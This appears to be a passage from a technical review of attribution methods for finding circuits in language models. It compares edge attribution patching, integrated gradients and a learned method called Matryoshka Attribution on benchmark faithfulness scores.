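| IG, whole parts | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

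EAP and RelP have the same average here, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method. EAP uses one ordinary gradient on the clean run and still does slightly better than EAP-IG. If saturation often gave important edges tiny gradients in this model, EAP should have scored lower. But the edges here connect whole heads and layers, so the result may not apply to individual neurons.

When scoring whole parts of a model, integrated gradients (IG) clearly beats attribution patching on the name and arithmetic tasks, but not on the others. Saturation could explain this advantage, but so could IG's ability to average out noise and correct for other kinds of curvature. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether the gradients that IG corrects were unusually small, and whether recomputing the attention softmax lets attribution patching match IG.

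*Matryoshka Attribution* introduces a method that learns the scores instead of calculating them from a formula. At each training step, the method randomly picks how many parts to keep and shifts the lower-scoring parts towards their values on the corrupted prompt. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the model's original behaviour. The gradients therefore come from many partly corrupted runs, not only from the clean one. With plain gradient descent and equal starting scores, the first step is on average a version of IG that gives the most weight to the middle of the path and none to its ends. Further training can move the scores away from IG's.

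In September 2026, the method led MIB's public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better, but a circuit that exactly matched the model at every size would score only about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits give the right answer a much bigger lead than the full model does. The paper notes that this measure can be misleading and adds another, based on how often circuits of different sizes still rank the right answer first, with more weight on small circuits. On that measure, the method beats IG or comes close behind it, depending on how the researchers divide up the model.

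The paper also compares how the methods rank whole heads and layers. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differ from Matryoshka Attribution's mainly in where they place the MLP blocks (the layers that contain the neurons), not the attention heads. AttnLRP's ranking is close to Matryoshka Attribution's, even though AttnLRP uses the ordinary derivative of the attention softmax. So saturated attention is probably not the main reason the weaker methods rank whole heads and layers badly, although Kramár and colleagues' results show that it matters for individual queries and keys.
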